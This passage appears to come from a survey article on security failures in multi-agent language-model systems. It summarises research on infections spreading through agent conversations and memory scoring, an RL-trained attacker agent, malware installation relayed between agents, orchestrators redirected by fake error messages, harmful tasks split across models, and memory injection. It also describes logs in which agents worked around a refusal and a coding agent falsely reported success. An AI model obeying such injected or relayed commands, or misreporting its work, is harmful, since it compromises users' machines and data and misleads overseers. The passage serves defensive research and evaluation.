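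In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They overwrote the system instructions of one agent and let the infection spread through conversation. It reached everyone after 4.7 turns on average in a town of 10, 6.3 turns in a town of 20 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50. If each agent talks to one other agent per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double each turn, so infecting 10 agents takes at least four turns and infecting 50 takes at least six. The infection spread at close to the maximum speed in the smallest town and further below it in the largest.

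The agents' memory determined whether the infection lasted. Before speaking, each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, with a language model scoring importance. GPT-4o gave the malicious text an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When the text also told the scoring model to give it full marks, it scored 10 every time and the infection reached everyone in the town. A test with one prompt and one reply involves no memory, so it could not have distinguished the two versions.

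### A trained attacker that needs only one message

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, used reinforcement learning to train one agent to attack another. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model that had no tools and could only talk to its target. The target, Qwen2.5-32B, could use tools such as email and online banking on a user's behalf. An attack succeeded if the target made the forbidden tool calls. This test avoids most of the problems with judge models, because a program can check which tools the target used and what it gave away.

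On 41 tasks that the attacker had not seen in training, its success rate was 67.0%. Before training, it succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, even with a system prompt that told it to be adversarial. That rate was low partly because the team kept only tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time and the target usually refused, but the improvement is still large. On tasks the attacker could solve at all, the average number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

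The attacker learned to send a short series of commands in the style of system instructions, about 70 tokens long, rather than the complicated persuasion Nellessen and Kachman expected. An attacker that could send up to three messages reached a peak success rate of 77.4% during training, only slightly higher than the 73.1% reached by an attacker limited to one message.

The team also tried the single-message attacker on models it had not been trained against. The table shows some of the results. The untrained attacker used the adversarial system prompt.

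| Target | Success, untrained attacker | Success, trained attacker | Refusals, untrained attacker | Refusals, trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.5% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 56.0% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 1.0% | 19.2% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.6% | 0.3% | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 69.9% | 99.5% |

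The last three models refused more often under the trained attack, much as GPT 5-mini did with the AgentHarm template. They may have detected that the series of commands was an attack. The gains on the first two models are smaller than they look, because an untrained attacker that stated its goal with no adversarial instructions already succeeded 40.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.1% against DeepSeek V3.1.

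Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist prompt injection did not protect it from this attack. The attacker succeeded 39.2% of the time against the trained version, Meta-SecAlign-8B, compared with 11.5% against the ordinary model. However, Meta-SecAlign-8B's protection depends on receiving untrusted text in a separate input role, and Nellessen and Kachman sent the attack through the normal chat channel.

They argue that attacks between agents are a separate threat from jailbreaks by users. In this experiment, the difference is small. The attacker writes where a user would write, and one message is enough, so a person who sent the same message to the same target should get much the same result. A single-agent test could therefore have found this failure if it had used the learned message and given the target its tools, but a test that used only direct requests would have missed most of it.

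### Commands from another agent

In the attacks so far, a picture, a self-copying text or a series of commands has to get past a model's safety training. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, studied a case in which the agent that does the damage receives nothing resembling a jailbreak. They tested whether 18 models would install malware on the computer they were running on. The command reached the model in a message from the user, in hidden text in a document that the agent looked up, or in a request from another agent that had read such a document.

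The attack worked on 17 of the 18 models as a direct message from the user, on 15 through a document and on all 18 as a request from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents and apply weaker safety rules to them than to people. But only Llama 4 refused the user and then obeyed the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document but not the direct message. For the remaining 15 models, a test on a single agent would have predicted the result.

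These counts may understate the difference, because the team called a model vulnerable if the attack worked even once across six versions of the prompt, with up to three attempts at each. The results for individual prompts are more informative. One prompt worked on every model when it came through another agent, and its success rate averaged 85.2% over the three routes. This implies an average of 77.8% for the two single-agent routes, so the route through another agent added about 22 percentage points for this prompt.

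It is less clear that trust explains the increase. Lupinacci and colleagues say they kept the agents' structure the same so that only trust between agents could affect the outcome. However, the user's message and the document surrounded the command with urgent demands and orders to ignore other knowledge, while the second agent received the bare command. The models that refused had recognised the malicious intent, and the surrounding text may have helped them do so. The second agent also had only one job, which was to carry out the first agent's instructions. To isolate trust, the team would have had to give an agent the same job both times and send it the same bare command, once from a user and once from another agent.

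Other results suggest that a message's label matters, but not always in the same way. As described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected a fabrication in another agent's message but accepted it in a tool result. Lee and Tiwari marked every message with the name of the agent that wrote it, but this alone reduced the success of their infection by only 5%. Telling a model that a text comes from another agent is evidently not enough to make it cautious.

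With more limited tools, the group could be safer than the single agent. Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the command line with a tool meant only to test network connections, then reran the attacks on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As single agents, all three could still be made to put the attacker's command into the tool's input. In the group, the second agent kept only the network address from the request, so the attack failed on all three models. When the tool was a file-search program that can also run commands, the attack worked against the group on all three. A single-agent test would have correctly predicted the group's risk with the file-search tool but overestimated it with the network tool.

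### Redirecting an orchestrator

An attacker can also exploit the way a group of agents decides what to do next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), users asked a group of agents for something harmless, such as the contents of a file or web page. The file or page contained a false error message saying that the agents had to run a program before they could read it. The agent that opened it reported the error accurately. The orchestrator treated the error as real and told another agent to run the program, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

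In this attack, each agent does roughly what its role requires, and none is told to ignore its instructions. The harmful request reaches the agent that runs code as an ordinary step in the orchestrator's plan. Triedman and colleagues compare this to the *confused deputy*, a long-known problem in computer security in which an attacker tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority.

The team tested the attack on three frameworks, with 60 runs for most combinations of model and orchestrator. The table compares the results for a malicious web page with those for a direct request to run similar harmful code. The range for AutoGen covers its three types of orchestrator.

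| Model | Refused direct request | Carried out direct request | Web page attack, AutoGen | Web page attack, MetaGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–73% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 88–100% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 73–88% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 33–60% | 2% |

On MetaGPT, the two GPT models were by far the most vulnerable to the web page, although a test with direct requests would have made them look the safest to use. Three older prompt-injection templates, which try to override an agent's instructions, succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a test that relied on known templates would also have given a false sense of safety.

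Triedman and colleagues sent the direct requests to the same groups of agents, so the table compares two ways of attacking a group. None of their baselines was a single agent that could both read the page and run code. Such an agent might have believed the false error message too. The results therefore show that the attack can get around refusals, but not how much of its success comes from dividing the job between agents.

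Some of the logs show failures that a single reply could not. In one run, the coding agent refused to produce anything malicious. The agent that read files then wrote a harmful program itself, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and a third agent ran it. In other runs, the coding agent noticed that the program was dangerous and wrote a warning in the code, but reported to the orchestrator that its task had succeeded. The orchestrator then told it to run the program. A refusal in a chat with one model usually ends the matter until the user tries again, but in these groups the other agents could work around it.

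Attacks sometimes succeeded more often when the orchestrator was more capable. In attacks on the framework Crew AI that aimed to steal personal data through a local file, the success rates with GPT-4o as orchestrator were 37% and 65%, depending on the model behind the other agents. The corresponding rates with GPT-4o-mini were 23% and 42%. Triedman and colleagues suggest that the stronger model follows the attack's steps more reliably.

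### Dividing a harmful task into harmless parts

An attacker can avoid refusals by splitting a harmful task so that no model sees all of it, without deceiving any agent about its own part. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) is about this kind of misuse, in which each model handles a part that looks harmless. For instance, an attacker could ask a capable model for the difficult but innocent pieces and then have a weaker, less restricted model combine them.

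When an attacker splits a harmful request among several agents, the harm lies in the combined result. Testing a single model on the complete request would suggest little danger, because a well-trained model refuses it. Grading each reply separately would also miss the harm, because each reply is acceptable by itself.

The attack needs several conversations but may need only one model. Jigsaw Puzzles, a method described by Mia and colleagues, splits a harmful question into pieces that the target reassembles during a conversation. A proper control would send the same parts to one model in separate conversations, so that it never sees them together. If this works just as well, the attack succeeds because the task is divided. A second model adds something only if it can do things the first can't or complies with requests the first refuses. To show that, the experimenter also has to test each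 model alone on the whole task.

Cooperating agents could also divide a harmful task in this way without an attacker planning it, as Tian and colleagues suggested in their account of the domino effect. An agent that accepts one of the smaller jobs may have no information about the job's purpose.

### Harm that the final answer does not reveal

Mia and colleagues found that an agent's plans and memory can remain unsafe even when its final response is safe. Memory can also delay an attack's effect. They cite MINJA, in which the attacker sends only ordinary queries. The agent stores some of the resulting text, then retrieves it in a later interaction and acts on it. Grading the reply to the attacker's message may miss the attack, and the later conversation in which the harm occurs may contain no malicious message from the user. The evidence for such attacks is still limited, and MINJA works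 only if the agent later retrieves the planted text.

Mia and colleagues tested one agent with several components, so a researcher could have found these failures without a group by reading the agent's records. Their rates also can't be applied directly to a group, because the next agent might reject an unsafe plan, as AutoDefense's checkers do with unsafe drafts, or carry it out without question, as in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests. Researchers still need to grade the intermediate steps in a group, where a plan that a single agent would write only for itself can become another agent's instructions. That agent may act on them before anyone has checked the final answer.

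Lupinacci and colleagues' results show that a final answer may not reveal what the agents did. In the attack through another agent, the user asked an innocent question about a document. All 18 systems answered it correctly and installed the malware in the background. A checker that saw only the draft reply would not have detected the attack.
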